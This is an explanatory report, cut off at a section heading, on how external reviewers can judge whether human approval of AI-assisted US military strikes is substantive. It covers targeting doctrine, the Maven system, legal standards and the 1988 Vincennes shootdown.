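# How to verify human approval of lethal strikes when AI speeds up targeting

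## How strikes are approved and what AI support changes

Before US forces attack a target, a person with the authority to order or refuse the strike, whom they call the target engagement authority, has to approve it. Commanders who use artificial intelligence (AI) to find and rank targets say that strikes still have a human approver. On 11 March 2026, in the second week of the US air campaign against Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot". In the same statement, reprinted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, he said that AI tools can do in seconds work that used to take hours or even days.

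A human can approve a strike without the approval meaning much. One approver may read the evidence on a proposed target and question the analyst before agreeing, while another clicks through a queue, but both leave a record of human approval. An external reviewer, meaning a person or body outside the chain of command that made the decision (such as an inspector general, court, legislature or UN mission), has to tell the two apart. To do that, the reviewer needs to know what reaches the approver, who has already checked it, and how much of the work software now does.

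### One nomination, six phases

The outline of the American process is public. *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting manual for all the services, divides the process into six phases, which can overlap: the commander's objectives and guidance, target development and prioritisation, capabilities analysis, the commander's decision and assignment of forces, mission planning and execution, and combat assessment. The Pentagon updated the manual in September 2024 and April 2026, so some details may have changed. The 2018 text is the latest version the public can read, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV.

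Suppose an analyst thinks a warehouse on the edge of a town holds missile parts. In phase one, which ends before anyone looks at the building, the joint force commander sets the campaign's objectives, decides which kinds of target matter most, establishes criteria for identifying them, and determines who else, if anyone, may validate targets or approve target lists.

In phase two, the analyst proposes the warehouse as a target, which is called a nomination. The nomination comes with an electronic folder called the target package. Over time, staff add the location, imagery, intelligence on what the building is for, the legal basis, and later the expected civilian harm. Two checks with easily confused names follow.

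Vetting checks the facts, such as whether the building is really a warehouse and whether it holds missile parts. The DoD Inspector General (2021), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, says that national intelligence agencies, including the CIA and the National Security Agency, do this work and that it nominally takes 10 days. Vetting is optional, so the warehouse can reach an approver without any national agency having looked at the evidence. The commander decides whether to request it, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against requesting it every time because that would strain the agencies and take effort away from the riskiest nominations. If the agencies do express doubts, the commander still has the authority to go ahead with the strike.

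Every nomination must pass validation before it counts as a target. The validators, usually operations staff, ask whether destroying the warehouse would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement (the force's own limits on when and how it may fire). Rechecking the intelligence is not their main job, so if the package describes a furniture shop as a missile store, they will be applying the rules to a false description.

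Staff also compare the warehouse with the no-strike list, a register of protected places such as hospitals, schools and religious sites. The manual calls for continuous updates, and the list needs them, because a school that nobody has entered gets no protection from it. (US intelligence maps had not caught up with the conversion of the school in Minab, Iran, that a US missile hit in February 2026, according to a preliminary assessment that Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports.)

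In phase three, planners work out which parts of the warehouse are vulnerable, which available weapons would work, and what else each weapon would damage. For the last step, called collateral damage estimation, trained and certified staff use a standard method to estimate the civilian casualties and destruction a strike would cause. If the expected harm exceeds the limit for the theatre, the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President. Under the manual, the decision may not rest on numbers alone. The estimate also depends on how the building was identified, because staff will not count families in a building that the package lists as a store.

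In the manual's fourth phase, "commander's decision", the commander decides on a list of targets. Staff merge the nominations from the different services into one draft, in order of priority, with a cut line where they expect aircraft and munitions to run out. The commander approves the draft, rejects it or approves it with changes, normally after a briefing that summarises the plan. A reviewer who asks for the approval of the warehouse may therefore receive a signature that covers the whole list.

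In phase five the orders go out and the last checks take place, some shortly before the strike. Positive identification means establishing, by eye or with sensors, that the object in view is what the package describes. Staff also validate the target again, checking whether the warehouse still matters to the plan and whether its location is accurate. According to the DoD Inspector General's report, the approver is responsible for positive identification as well as for approving the strike, though the Pentagon blacked out Central Command's three specific requirements before publishing the report. The approver must also refuse an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive for the military advantage. A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises on such questions and on the rules of engagement, but the decision belongs to the commander or the approver, who need not be the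 same person.

Combat assessment follows the strike. Analysts judge the damage to the warehouse, the performance of the weapon and the harm to civilians, and recommend whether to strike again. Their findings inform the next round of target nominations.

### Targets that will not wait

A warehouse stays where it is, so staff can take it through these phases in order, which is called deliberate targeting. If the missile parts leave on a truck, the force has perhaps an hour, and it switches to dynamic targeting, the procedure for targets that emerge during operations. Dynamic targeting has six quick steps, all within phase five: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In the target step, staff validate the truck, check it against the no-strike list, choose a weapon, estimate collateral damage and obtain the approver's decision. The Joint Chiefs of Staff hold dynamic targets to the same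 general standard of intelligence but accept that staff may know less about them when the strike takes place. Where one aircraft carries both the camera and the missile, finding and fixing can happen almost at once, and the manual allows for a "much abbreviated" approval.

Dynamic targeting rarely leaves time for ten days of vetting. The DoD Inspector General adds that some deliberate targets don't either, when the command needs a quick turnaround. Conversely, a dynamic target may be a site that has been on a target list for years but was left out of the current day's plan. The U.S. Air Force made a related point in its revised doctrine of May 2026, which its *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) summarizes as dynamic targeting being a process and not a type of mission. Reviewers can infer little from the label, so they need to check whether anyone vetted each nomination.

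### Where Maven comes in

A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or describes possible targets, or proposes how to strike them, and leaves the decision to a person. The Pentagon's main one is the Maven Smart System, from the data company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to sort through drone footage that analysts had no time to watch. A Pentagon official told a conference that about 50,000 people used the system in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

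The Maven Smart System's first contribution is to put drone video, radar, satellite images and signals intelligence on a single map. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, puts the number of sources feeding Central Command's version in 2024 at 179. Analysts used to gather this data from separate systems, sometimes as printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, estimates that they spent 97 percent of their time getting the data and 3 percent analysing it.

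Next, in the detection step, image-recognition models scan the feeds and draw yellow boxes around possible targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones, as Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* describes. An analyst then confirms or corrects the label. CSIS calls this human validation, an unfortunate term because it is unrelated to validation in the targeting manual. Confirming that a box contains a truck does not establish whether the truck is a lawful target.

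A 2019 strike in Syria shows the difference. During the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven's software detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) retells the account of the survivor, who lost an arm and said that the three men inside were farm labourers on their way home. The other two died. The US military rejected the claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review. The software correctly detected a vehicle, but that did not establish who was in it, which was what mattered.

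Maven also pairs targets with weapons, which covers phase three and part of phase four. A user selects a detected object, and the software proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, with time to strike, distance and fuel for each. The user can order the strike from the same screen and watch the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this had previously taken eight or nine systems, with people "literally moving detections left and right". That was slower, but those people also looked at the detections as they moved them, and each handover gave someone a chance to notice that a building looked wrong, though they may not have done so often.

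Language models, the newest layer, let users question the data in ordinary English, look for patterns across thousands of detections, or ask for possible courses of action. Klare describes commanders using them to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, in order of strategic importance. After a strike, the system can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Anthropic's model Claude did this work in the Iran campaign. The Pentagon has since moved to replace it after a dispute over Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

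AI support does not remove the approver, but it means the approver receives more nominations, in a more finished state, with less of the reasoning visible. The journalist Katrina Manson, whose 2026 book is the source of much of what is publicly known about Project Maven, describes an army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic, came round, and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the machine had flagged each item (GZERO Media, 2026). Her account shows that a package can reach an approver with a human confirmation already in it that adds almost nothing. It cannot show how approvers behave, because it concerns one soldier confirming potential targets at an earlier stage.

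CSIS takes the opposite view, that Maven speeds up targeting without any loss of analytical rigour or quality of judgment, but it offers no measurements to support this. The accuracy figures in circulation come from US military tests in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive*. Those tests predate two years of development and much of the language-model layer, and they measured whether the software could tell a truck from a tree, not whether a target nomination was sound. Newer figures do not seem to be public. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the Iran campaign when it was a few weeks old.

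### How much faster

Speed is better documented, although the figures in circulation measure different things and press accounts often run them together.

| Figure | Date | What it is | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 20 staff match a 2003 targeting cell of more than 2,000 | 2023–24 exercises, published August 2024 | Exercise result | CSIS; CSET |
| 1,000 targets a day, then 5,000 with language models | Reported May 2026 | Capacity | GZERO Media |
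| 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour | March 2026 | Capacity | Tom's Hardware |
| More than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours of the Iran war | From 28 February 2026 | Operational count | CSIS |
| 5,500 targets struck | By 11 March 2026 | Operational count | CSET |
| 300 to 500 targets a day | After three weeks of war | Outside estimate of operations | Newsmax |
| More than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days | To early April 2026 | Operational count | Klare; Harper |

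In the exercise, the army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with one hundredth of the staff. The comparison covers staff and output but not how many wrong nominations each team let through, and nobody dies from a wrong nomination in an exercise.

The capacity figures are less reliable. One thousand recommendations an hour would be 24,000 a day, nearly five times the higher of Manson's two figures, so the two sources' figures must measure different things. A recommendation might be a detection, a full nomination or a pairing of one target with one weapon. The hourly figure comes from the head of the agency that then ran much of Maven, speaking at Palantir's own conference.

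Only the operational counts concern strikes that took place, and even those differ for the first day. CSIS reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets, while Tech Brew reports that it helped pick and prioritise around 1,000. Over the 38 days the average was about 340 targets a day, which is a third of the lower daily capacity and about 7 percent of the higher one. If the capacity figures are roughly right, the software did not limit the campaign. The gap between 5,000 and 340 could reflect careful approvers turning targets down, but shortages of aircraft or munitions would produce the same gap, and so would capacity that nobody used.

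The counts also do not measure how long anyone spent on a decision. One thousand strikes in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but several approvers can work at once, and commands keep folders on likely targets for their war plans long before a war starts. Staff may have studied some of the first day's targets for years. Such preparation is a weaker justification for quick approvals later in a campaign, as the prepared folders run out and new target lists arrive within minutes of the last strike.

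### What the Pentagon promises

In April 2026, just over a month into the Iran campaign, the Pentagon approved a revised edition of its targeting manual without announcing it. Bloomberg saw the text. According to NDTV's account of that reporting, the manual describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating each action, and predicts a move towards "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. It also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, adds material on reducing civilian harm, and states that commanders remain responsible whatever tool they use. It calls for clear ethical guidelines on AI-enhanced decisions but does not provide any.

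Asked about the revision, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets, and that commanders stay in charge of every decision. The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets* reports that the Pentagon had said much the same earlier that day, 25 June, when it announced new AI tools that would continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options.

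These statements are about who decides. By that standard, a commander who approves a ranked list after a short briefing is as much in charge of every decision as one who opens each package and sends a third of them back. The word "select" is also ambiguous. If software ranks the candidates and a person takes them from the top, the Pentagon would accept that the person selected them, but others might not.

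Confirming that the approval steps took place does not show whether human review affected the decisions. The DoD Inspector General compared Central Command's rules with a sample of its past strikes and concluded that from June 2015 to November 2019 officials had followed the procedures for choosing targets and approving strikes, citing numerous meetings, video conferences, briefings and policies. Judging by the published text, an approver who attended every one of those meetings and agreed to everything would have passed. An external reviewer has the harder task of working out which strikes would have been different if every nomination had gone straight to the unit that fires, without the approver's review.

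## What makes an approval substantive

To work out which strikes the approver's review changed, an external reviewer needs a standard that an approval can fail. The Pentagon's assurances do not provide one, since any approval by an authorised person meets them. A more useful standard is substantive approval, which requires that the approver had the information, time, competence and authority to refuse, and would have answered differently had the evidence been different. Most parts of this standard come from existing law on war and on how companies treat drivers and borrowers, though the phrase itself is not a legal term.

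### What the law of war requires

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that protects civilians in international armed conflicts, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must not attack if they expect civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military advantage, and they must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, though it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. In July 2023, the Pentagon revised its Law of War Manual to require commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives.

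When Britain ratified the treaty, it took "feasible" to mean what is practicable in all the circumstances at the time, including military ones. A crew chasing a missile launcher on a truck can check less than a planning staff choosing among buildings, so the standard demands less of it. AI can both raise and lower what is feasible. If software can compare a building with last month's imagery in a few seconds, the comparison is feasible, and a force that skips it has a poorer excuse than it would have had in 2003. But the same software produces more nominations, which leaves less time for each. The law does not seem settled on whether commanders can plead a shortage of time that their own strike schedule created, though the plea looks weak for a building that will still be there next week.

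Courts judge the result by what a reasonable commander would have done, without the benefit of hindsight. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas quotes Gary Corn, a former lawyer for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who said that when software is involved, investigators would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output behind it.

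The reasonable-commander standard tests the decision itself more than how the approver reached it. Suppose an approver accepts 100 nominations without opening any of them, and 95 are sound. A reasonable commander would have approved those 95 too, so a court that looked only at results would find fault with five at most. The duty to verify is stricter because it applies to the approver's conduct. An approver who checked nothing, and had no reason to think that anyone else had, may have breached it 100 times. Conversely, an approver who studies a package carefully but is misled by a convincing deception has made a lawful, substantive and wrong decision. A reviewer therefore cannot infer the quality of an approval from whether the strike hit the right target.

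Experts who advised the tribunal's prosecutor on NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia wrote that if precautions work in a very high percentage of cases, a few failures do not necessarily make them inadequate. That is a good reason to examine many approvals and not just one notorious strike. But the percentage has to measure how often the checking works, and the 95 sound nominations in the example above were sound because of whoever prepared them.

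### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's 2023 policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". US diplomats told UN negotiators in 2018 that "appropriate" was a flexible term because no single level of judgment suits every context. That flexibility makes sense for weapon designers, since a missile interceptor and a bomber need different controls, but it gives a reviewer nothing to test. It is unclear whether the directive covers the Maven Smart System, because it applies to weapon systems and Maven gives its proposals to a person. The Pentagon's 2020 guidelines on AI cover more than weapons, but they use nearly the same words.

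On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, according to Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (2026). The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new version seems to be public. The order matters little for the strikes on Iran up to early April, because the 2023 text was still in effect when Lyngaas wrote in May.

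Members of Congress have tried to define the phrase. The *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, which Senator Mark Kelly introduced on 4 June, defines ultimate human responsibility as the ability of a commander or operator to exercise "informed human agency": to understand the weapon's operational context, to supervise, intervene in or terminate the use of force, and to ensure compliance with the law. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed's U.S. Senate bill (2026) instead sorts autonomous weapons into two levels of human judgment according to the risk to human life if the system fails. Coons's office explains in its *RAIDA One Pager* (2026) that operators must remain able to monitor a system, detect unintended behaviour and switch it off.

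The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for fiscal 2027 takes most of its language on the subject from the Coons-Reed bill and includes substantial parts of Kelly's. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the main requirements are that systems allow supervision and intervention, include fail-safes, give controllers adequate monitoring data and keep records of how they selected targets. The draft would also make the old phrase a legal requirement by barring the use of AI to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports.

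These requirements mostly concern what a system must let people do. The army targeter in Katrina Manson's account clicked "accept" again and again. The targeter could presumably have intervened at any point, so the software might meet every requirement even if the human check added nothing. Kelly's bill also qualifies its design requirements with "to the maximum extent practicable", and adds "when appropriate given system design" to several of them.

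The draft is not law. It is section 1653 of *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), titled "Requirements for human oversight of use of force by the Department of Defense". A motion to take up the bill failed in July by 50 votes to 46, and by mid-November the Senate had not returned to it, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The House passed its own version in July. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complains in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* that the House draft did nothing to strengthen human control. The leaders of the two armed services committees were still negotiating a joint text after Thanksgiving, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. If Congress does not pass a joint text by 3 January 2027, both bills expire and drafting starts again under Democratic chairs, with Reed in line to lead the Senate committee.

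The UN talks on autonomous weapons offer even less help. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) notes that the expert group in Geneva has moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". "Context-appropriate" has the same weakness as "appropriate". The group's 2025 draft covers only weapons that can identify or select targets and engage them without human intervention in those tasks, so it excludes software that passes a recommendation to an approver. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block a tighter definition.

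### Tests from data-protection law

European data-protection regulators have dealt with a closely related problem. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts important decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing. A company could try to evade the rule by having an employee approve each decision, so regulators had to define what counts as human involvement. In guidance finalised in February 2018, they said that a company cannot fabricate this involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies the machine's output without actually influencing the result does not count.

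The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to Uber in April 2023. Uber's software had flagged drivers for suspected fraud, and the company deactivated their accounts. Uber said employees on its risk team had examined the cases, and a lower court had accepted this. The appeal court found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, and it had not heard the drivers before dismissing them.

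For a reviewer of strikes, the most useful part of the ruling is that Uber had to show its review was real, because it held the evidence about its own process. A general assurance that staff had looked at the cases was not enough, and a Pentagon statement that a human is always in the loop is the same kind of assurance.

Later that year the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. It held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding on a loan. By the same reasoning, ranking targets with software may itself be the decision if approvers nearly always choose from the top of the list.

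Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act does not specify what makes involvement meaningful, though ministers can make regulations about which cases qualify. The European guidance of 2018 is more useful to reviewers because it names things they can check.

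None of these rules govern strikes, and the comparison has limits. Uber could have waited a week and telephoned the driver, whereas a military force often cannot wait and cannot ask the people in a building who they are. This is a reason to allow approvers less time than a civilian court would expect. But a strike cannot be reversed the way Uber can restore an account, which is a reason to ask more of approvers when time allows.

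### The five criteria

These texts directly support four of the criteria. The European guidance covers information, competence, authority and influence on the result, which is close to sensitivity. Kelly's bill specifies that operators need enough information about a system's status and "decision logic" to oversee it, regular assessments of whether they can identify targets manually, and a way to report concerns without fear of reprisal. Neither text mentions time. That criterion comes from the duty to do everything feasible and from writers on autonomous weapons such as the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who lists enough time to deliberate among the conditions for human control of an attack.

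| Criterion | What it requires | What would show that it is unmet |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The approver can see the evidence on what the target is and who is there, with its source and age, and any doubts that others raised | The package left out a known doubt or the date of the imagery; the approver could not open the sources; every source goes back to one record |
| Time | The approver has long enough to examine whatever is still open | The approval came before anyone could have read the parts that mattered, though the target could have waited |
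| Competence | The approver understands the evidence and knows how often the software errs on this kind of target | The approver had no training in identifying targets without the software, or cannot explain what its confidence score means |
| Authority to refuse | The approver can say no, and the refusal holds | Superiors overrode or punished refusals; strikes went ahead unless someone objected; refusing took a written justification and approving did not |
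| Sensitivity to the evidence | Different evidence would have produced a different answer | The approver also accepted packages with plainly weaker or contradictory evidence; the reasons given do not match the file |

Time and competence are matters of degree, so a reviewer will have to argue about how much of each was enough. Authority leaves less room for argument, because an approver whose refusals are not upheld is not making the decision. Nearly every approver has formal authority to refuse, so having it proves little, and the reviewer has to look at what happened to approvers who used it.

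Information, time, competence and authority make a well-founded refusal possible. Sensitivity concerns whether the approver would have refused if the evidence had warranted it. An approver can have the other four and still approve everything out of fatigue, deference or automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking). Sensitivity is therefore the most important of the five. It is also the hardest to establish, because it concerns a hypothetical decision. A careful approver and a careless one would both approve a sound target, so a single such approval cannot show sensitivity. The reviewer has to compare the approver's decisions across packages that differ in the strength of their evidence.

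Refusals can mislead too. An approver who turns down a third of all nominations may be responding only to a shortage of bombs. What matters is whether the approver responds to evidence about the attack's lawfulness: what the target is, who is near it and what the strike would achieve. An approver may also consider some of this evidence and overlook the rest, for example by questioning every casualty estimate but never asking how anyone identified the building. A finding should therefore name the kind of evidence to which the approver responded.

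### Three hard cases

Suppose a general approves a strike on a bunker in ten seconds, after analysts have worked on it for six hours, a lawyer has read the file, and staff have estimated the collateral damage. Ten seconds is too short to read anything, but it may be enough, because Article 57 binds those who plan as well as those who decide, and the general need not repeat checks that others made properly. Whether it is enough depends on whether a doubt would have reached the general. If an analyst who noticed a playground in the second hour could have stopped the strike, or put the playground in the first line of the briefing, the general can reasonably take the absence of a warning as a sign that the staff found nothing. If the staff spent the six hours choosing a weapon and filling in forms, the general learns nothing from the absence of a warning, and the approval is not substantive.

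Staff cannot do all the work in advance, though, because the approver still has to judge whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. Ten seconds may be enough for an isolated site where no civilian deaths are expected. If twelve deaths are expected in the apartment block next door, ten seconds seems too short, unless the approver had already considered the case at an earlier briefing.

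In another command, a careful officer spends 20 minutes on a summary that a language model wrote from several hundred reports. The officer has time, training and the power to refuse. But if the model left out a report that families had moved into the building, the officer would approve the strike as if that report did not exist. The approval would fail on information and sensitivity because it depends on the summary rather than the underlying evidence, and another 20 minutes with the same summary would not help.

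Commanders have always worked from summaries, but they can ask a staff officer what a summary leaves out, and that officer has usually read at least some of the original reports. A model can answer the same question, but the commander cannot check its answer without opening the reports. The case for calling an approval substantive looks much stronger if the commander could open them and did so for the facts that mattered.

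In July 2026, three members of the House proposed a remedy, the *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026). For five years after becoming law, the bill would require commanders to confirm any AI-generated target through a source that is not AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This would help the careful officer if the source were a person watching the building, but not if an analyst confirmed the target from the same outdated database entry that the software had used. The officer needs a source with a separate origin, and whether AI was involved matters less.

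Approval of a class of targets in advance is the most difficult case. Suppose a commander authorises attacks on any mobile missile launcher inside a certain area for the next 48 hours. The commander can carefully consider whether launchers are worth the risk, how many civilians live in the area, and when the permission should lapse, but cannot respond to evidence about a particular truck that nobody has seen yet. The approval may be substantive for the class, but it does not extend to the claim that this truck is a launcher.

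The reviewer has to find out who made that judgment. If a pilot or an operations officer did, the five criteria apply to that person, and the commander's order is only context. If software matched the truck to the class and a weapon was fired without anyone checking the match, no person approved the target. Whatever the force calls it, the arrangement would then fit the definition of an autonomous weapon system in Kelly's bill, which covers any weapon system that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a ...". A narrow class with a distinctive signature, such as radars that are transmitting, leaves less to judge in each case than a class such as "vehicles associated with the militia", where nearly all the judgment lies in deciding whether a particular vehicle belongs.

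### Where control lies

How to judge these cases depends on where in the process human control has to be, which is disputed. One side, including Article 36, the British campaign group that popularised the term "meaningful human control", places it in the decision on each individual attack. Sharkey wants the person who decides to be fully aware of the target area, to take an active mental part in the attack and to have a way to call it off quickly. On this view, a review should concentrate on the final approver. If that person fails the criteria, the approval fails, however good the staff work was, so the approval by the general who took ten seconds would probably fail.

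The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof disagrees. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she describes a fighter pilot who releases satellite-guided bombs at coordinates that others chose, perhaps through cloud and without seeing the target. The pilot alone has little control over what the bombs hit and too little information to decide whether the attack is lawful. Yet few people would say the attack lacked human control, because planners, analysts, lawyers and commanders had each made part of the decision beforehand. Ekelhof concludes that control is distributed across the targeting process, and that looking for it in one person at one moment misdescribes how armed forces work.

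Hepworth and colleagues argue that meaningful human control assumes a micromanaging approach to machines. They propose "meaningful human command" instead, modelled on the way commanders give subordinates an intent and limits and then trust them to act. A reviewer who adopted this view would look beyond the final click to the commander's orders, and check whether the intent was clear, the limits were tight enough and anyone monitored the results. This approach suits the approval of a class of targets well. But it depends on subordinates who understand the intent and notice when the facts no longer fit it, and Hepworth and colleagues judge that machines meet several principles of this style of command only in some contexts.

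Ekelhof is right about the pilot, and a review that examines only the final approver will miss errors introduced earlier. But a claim of distributed control is hard to disprove, because everyone in the chain can point to someone else. How many errors distributed control catches also depends on whether the checks are independent. Suppose a force produces 80 wrong nominations, and each passes three people who would each catch half of the errors that reach them. If they check independently, 10 wrong nominations get through. If all three rely on the same database entry and miss the same errors, 40 get through. The records would list three human checks in both cases.

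AI support makes this worse by removing people from the middle of the process, which Ekelhof's pilot example does not capture. In one exercise, about 20 staff matched the output of a cell of 2,000, leaving far fewer people who could share control. According to Small Wars Journal, the New Yorker found that Maven's users needed four clicks to get from identifying a target to destroying it. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. If the earlier checks are gone, control depends more on the final approval, whichever theory one prefers.

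The practical course for a reviewer is to start from the final approval and work backwards. For each fact that the strike's lawfulness depended on, such as what the building was and whether civilians were inside, the reviewer looks for the last person who checked it against something other than the record they had received. The five criteria apply to that person, who may be an analyst who checked the fact two days before the approval. If there is no such person, nobody verified the fact, and the final approver's care cannot make up for that. However, the approver is responsible for judging whether the expected civilian harm was excessive, so the criteria apply to the approver alone for that judgment.

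## How approval failed in earlier fast targeting

Investigators have traced the events that led to the final approval of several attacks that killed people nobody meant to kill. Most of these attacks took place before AI had any part in targeting, but in every case someone with authority agreed to fire. The investigators could often reconstruct what that person believed and compare it with the facts.

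### An airliner that seemed to dive

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, which was carrying about 290 people, over the Persian Gulf. The ship carried Aegis, then the Navy's most advanced radar and missile system. The cruiser was exchanging fire with Iranian speedboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force also used, and flew towards the ship.

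Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first radar contact and the decision to fire. The captain, William Rogers, learned of the aircraft about halfway through and had less than a minute to decide, according to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which contains Rear Admiral William Fogarty's report and his superiors' comments. Rogers also consulted his own superior, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who agreed and told him to warn the aircraft first. Both men believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter. Shortly before he fired, Rogers heard that it was descending towards his ship and gaining speed.

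Navy analysts found from the ship's data tapes that the aircraft had climbed steadily since take-off. It was at 12,950 feet and flying at 385 knots when the ship fired its first missile. Several crew members remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet, and the ship reported the same altitude to headquarters, with the aircraft descending at 445 knots. One supervisor's memory of 7,800 feet matched the tapes' reading from 33 seconds after the missiles hit, when the airliner was falling into the sea. A reviewer who had only the crew's statements would have found several witnesses agreeing on the wrong altitude.

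The F-14 label came from a single reading. An operator had selected the airliner on his screen as it left the airfield, but he had to move the zone from which his equipment read identification signals by hand. He left the zone over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds, and the equipment could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground there. The petty officer tracking the airliner then repeatedly announced that it was descending, although his own display would have shown it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, meaning that someone under stress who is sure of the story may reject data that do not fit it. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats passed the reports on without checking his console, and told investigators that he had reacted to people he trusted.

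There were two chances to correct the mistake. One officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard. On the frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles away, Commander David Carlson saw on his own radar that the aircraft was climbing steadily and judged it to be an airliner. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018) recounts that Carlson kept this to himself because he assumed that the Aegis ship had a better picture than he did. Less had no usable data link to the Aegis ship and had to rely on what its crew told him, so his agreement was a second approval based on the same wrong report.

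Rogers did respond to some evidence. His adviser wanted to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but Rogers held off because nobody had detected the electronic signals that would have supported identifying it as an F-14. By the criteria for a substantive approval, the clearest failure was in the information Rogers received, and his adviser was the last person who could easily have corrected it.

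The senior officers disagreed about whether the false reports that the aircraft was descending mattered. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the last report might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended the captain and thought it unlikely that the report had decided the outcome, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. But Fogarty considered altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft meant no harm. If the correct altitude would have made no difference, the approval did not depend on some of the best evidence on the ship.

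Nobody has fully explained the reports of a descent. Fogarty suggested that the petty officer, or those listening to him, had confused range with altitude. According to Cox, part of the confusion arose because Rogers asked about the aircraft by its old track number, 4474, which the computer had reassigned to a US Navy jet descending towards its carrier, so the answer he received accurately described the jet. Fogarty's timeline gives this some support, since it records an operator selecting track 4474 for five seconds about two minutes before the launch, with a speed of 448 knots, close to what the crew reported for the airliner. But Fogarty ruled out one kind of track mix-up on the data link between ships, and did not mention this one in his conclusions.

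The first public account repeated the crew's errors. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Crowe told reporters the plane had been diving and was outside its air corridor, and that Fogarty found neither was true. Crowe also said the *Vincennes* had been in international waters. Four years later he confirmed to Congress that it had been in Iranian waters, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Adm. Crowe Denies Vincennes Sought to Provoke Attacks* (1992). Cox writes that Fogarty's investigators knew this, but that the military blacked it out of the version of their report it released in 1988.

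### Three weeks and one wrong building

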